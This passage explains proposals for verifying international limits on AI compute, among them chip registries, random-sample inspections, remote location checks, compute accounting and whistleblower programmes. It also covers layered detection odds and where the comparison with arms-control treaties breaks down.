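Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to detect any removal. This could start immediately if governments allowed it. The inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 100 of a site's 10,000 declared chips are missing, and inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random from the registry and look for those chips, they have about a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only ten are missing, the chance is about 26 percent. To find undeclared chips, inspectors have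 to pick chips from the racks and look them up in the registry.

Inspectors could also check declarations against a site's design. Nuclear inspectors compare a plant's declared design with the building itself, partly to learn whether it could do more than the state has said. At a data centre, they could compare the power supply, cooling and floor plan with the declared chips. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and 20,000 declared GB200s would use about 42 megawatts, leaving enough power for more than 27,000 others. The spare capacity could have an innocent explanation, because developers often build before their chips arrive. Baker and colleagues also want to compare scans of a chip's circuits with its stated design to check for hidden functions, but they list this among the problems that still need research.

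A chip could also prove roughly where it is, without an on-site inspection, by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of the server. This method reveals little about what the owner is doing. But someone who extracted a chip's secret identifying key could have another machine answer in its place, so the method probably needs chips with better protection than today's.

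Satellite images can help find undeclared sites and reveal few secrets, but Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Even a complete registry would not show whether a developer was using its chips to serve customers or to train a prohibited model. Both papers therefore discuss "compute accounting". The operator declares what each group of chips did. Inspectors verify as many of the declared chip-hours as they can, then work out whether the unverified remainder would be enough for a violation.

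Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and inspectors verify 20 million of them. At 35 percent utilisation, the other 1.6 million chip-hours could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, well below a limit of 10²⁵. But if ten such sites had the same remainder and could train together, they could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed the limit. Inspectors would therefore need to add up the unverified time across sites and might have to include fairly small ones.

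It is difficult to verify what a chip-hour was used for. Inspectors could repeat part of the declared work on other computers and compare the results, but they would need the developer's code and data, and both sides would have to be confident that the computers used for the check would not leak them. Inspectors could also attach devices that intercept the data passing between chips, or measure electricity use and compare it with what the declared work should need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* says it is difficult to identify work from power use alone when a well-funded government is trying to disguise it.

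Two other proposals would reveal less. One would put a secure processor beside each chip to compare the chip's memory with the declared work and keep the details confidential. The paper estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The other would restrict the connections between groups of chips and would not require inspectors to read any code. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, enough to send text answers to users but too slow for the large exchanges of data in a distributed training run.

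Whistleblower programmes and interviews could test almost any declaration and need no new technology. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 200 people know and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18 percent, and a government could lower it further by picking the most loyal people.

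| Method | What it mainly tests | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Completeness, if it starts from makers' records | Who owns which chips, and where | Possible with existing methods, but past smuggling leaves gaps |
| Site inspections | Correctness of the count; completeness at known sites | Equipment and layout | Could start now, with access |
| Cameras | Whether declared chips stay in place | Staff and equipment | Could start now, with access |
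| Building design checks | Whether a site has room for undeclared chips | Layout and power supply | Uses ordinary engineering knowledge |
| Satellite images | Completeness of the list of sites | Little | Already in use |
| Remote location checks | Whether declared chips are where the owner says | General location | Probably needs more secure chips |
| Checks on chip use | Correctness of declared work; completeness at known sites | Models, data and code, without strong protection | Mostly needs years of research |
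| Whistleblowers and interviews | Both | Whatever staff know | Could start soon, with uncertain results |

Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six largely independent layers: security features in chips, network devices, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer had an even chance of missing a violation and the failures were independent, all six would miss it 1.6 percent of the time. But the first three layers, which are technical, are not ready. The other three would all miss a violation 12.5 percent of the time if their failures were independent, and up to 50 percent of the time if they failed together. They might well fail together, because a small and loyal group could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and would give spies fewer people to recruit.

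### How far the comparison with arms control holds

Advanced chips are in some ways easier to count than tanks and troops. They come from a few makers, have serial numbers, and use a lot of electricity when thousands of them work together. A treaty could define an AI chip by its speed, much as the treaty on conventional forces defined a tank by its weight and gun.

Inspectors can verify a limit on tanks by counting them, because tanks cannot quickly be converted to another use. Counting chips is not enough, because a developer can switch a chip from answering customers to training a model without changing the hardware. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did not cover equipment east of the Urals, and an AI agreement would have a similar gap if developers could rent chips in countries that had not joined.

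Models are even harder to count than chips. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The Soviet Union could leave a destroyed tank's wreckage for satellites to photograph, but a developer that deletes a model has no comparable way to prove that no copy exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* suggests using strong security to keep models inside monitored data centres, but this works only for models that have never left them. Nobody can withdraw every copy of a model once its developer has published the parameters.

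Better training methods also weaken any fixed compute limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations after three years. If it falls sixfold a year, about 4.6 × 10²³ would be enough. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same level of capability, and each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection.

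Verifying AI declarations can also put more secrets at risk than verifying conventional weapons did, because an inspector with access to a model's parameters might copy the model. Baker and colleagues also warn that a verification system could hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They suggest limiting it to very large uses of compute and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

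*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* is more hopeful than these problems might suggest, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a building at any time can rely less on sensors. But governments would have to want an agreement enough to grant such access, and in 2026 even voluntary assessors at OpenAI could not read the company's internal messages.

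Baker and colleagues note that if a government refused access, others could presume it was hiding a violation, as has happened with nuclear weapons, or treat the refusal as a violation of procedure. The second choice is safer for anyone estimating capability, because governments can respond to the refusal without adding hidden chips to their estimate the way many of them added hidden weapons to their estimates of Iraq.
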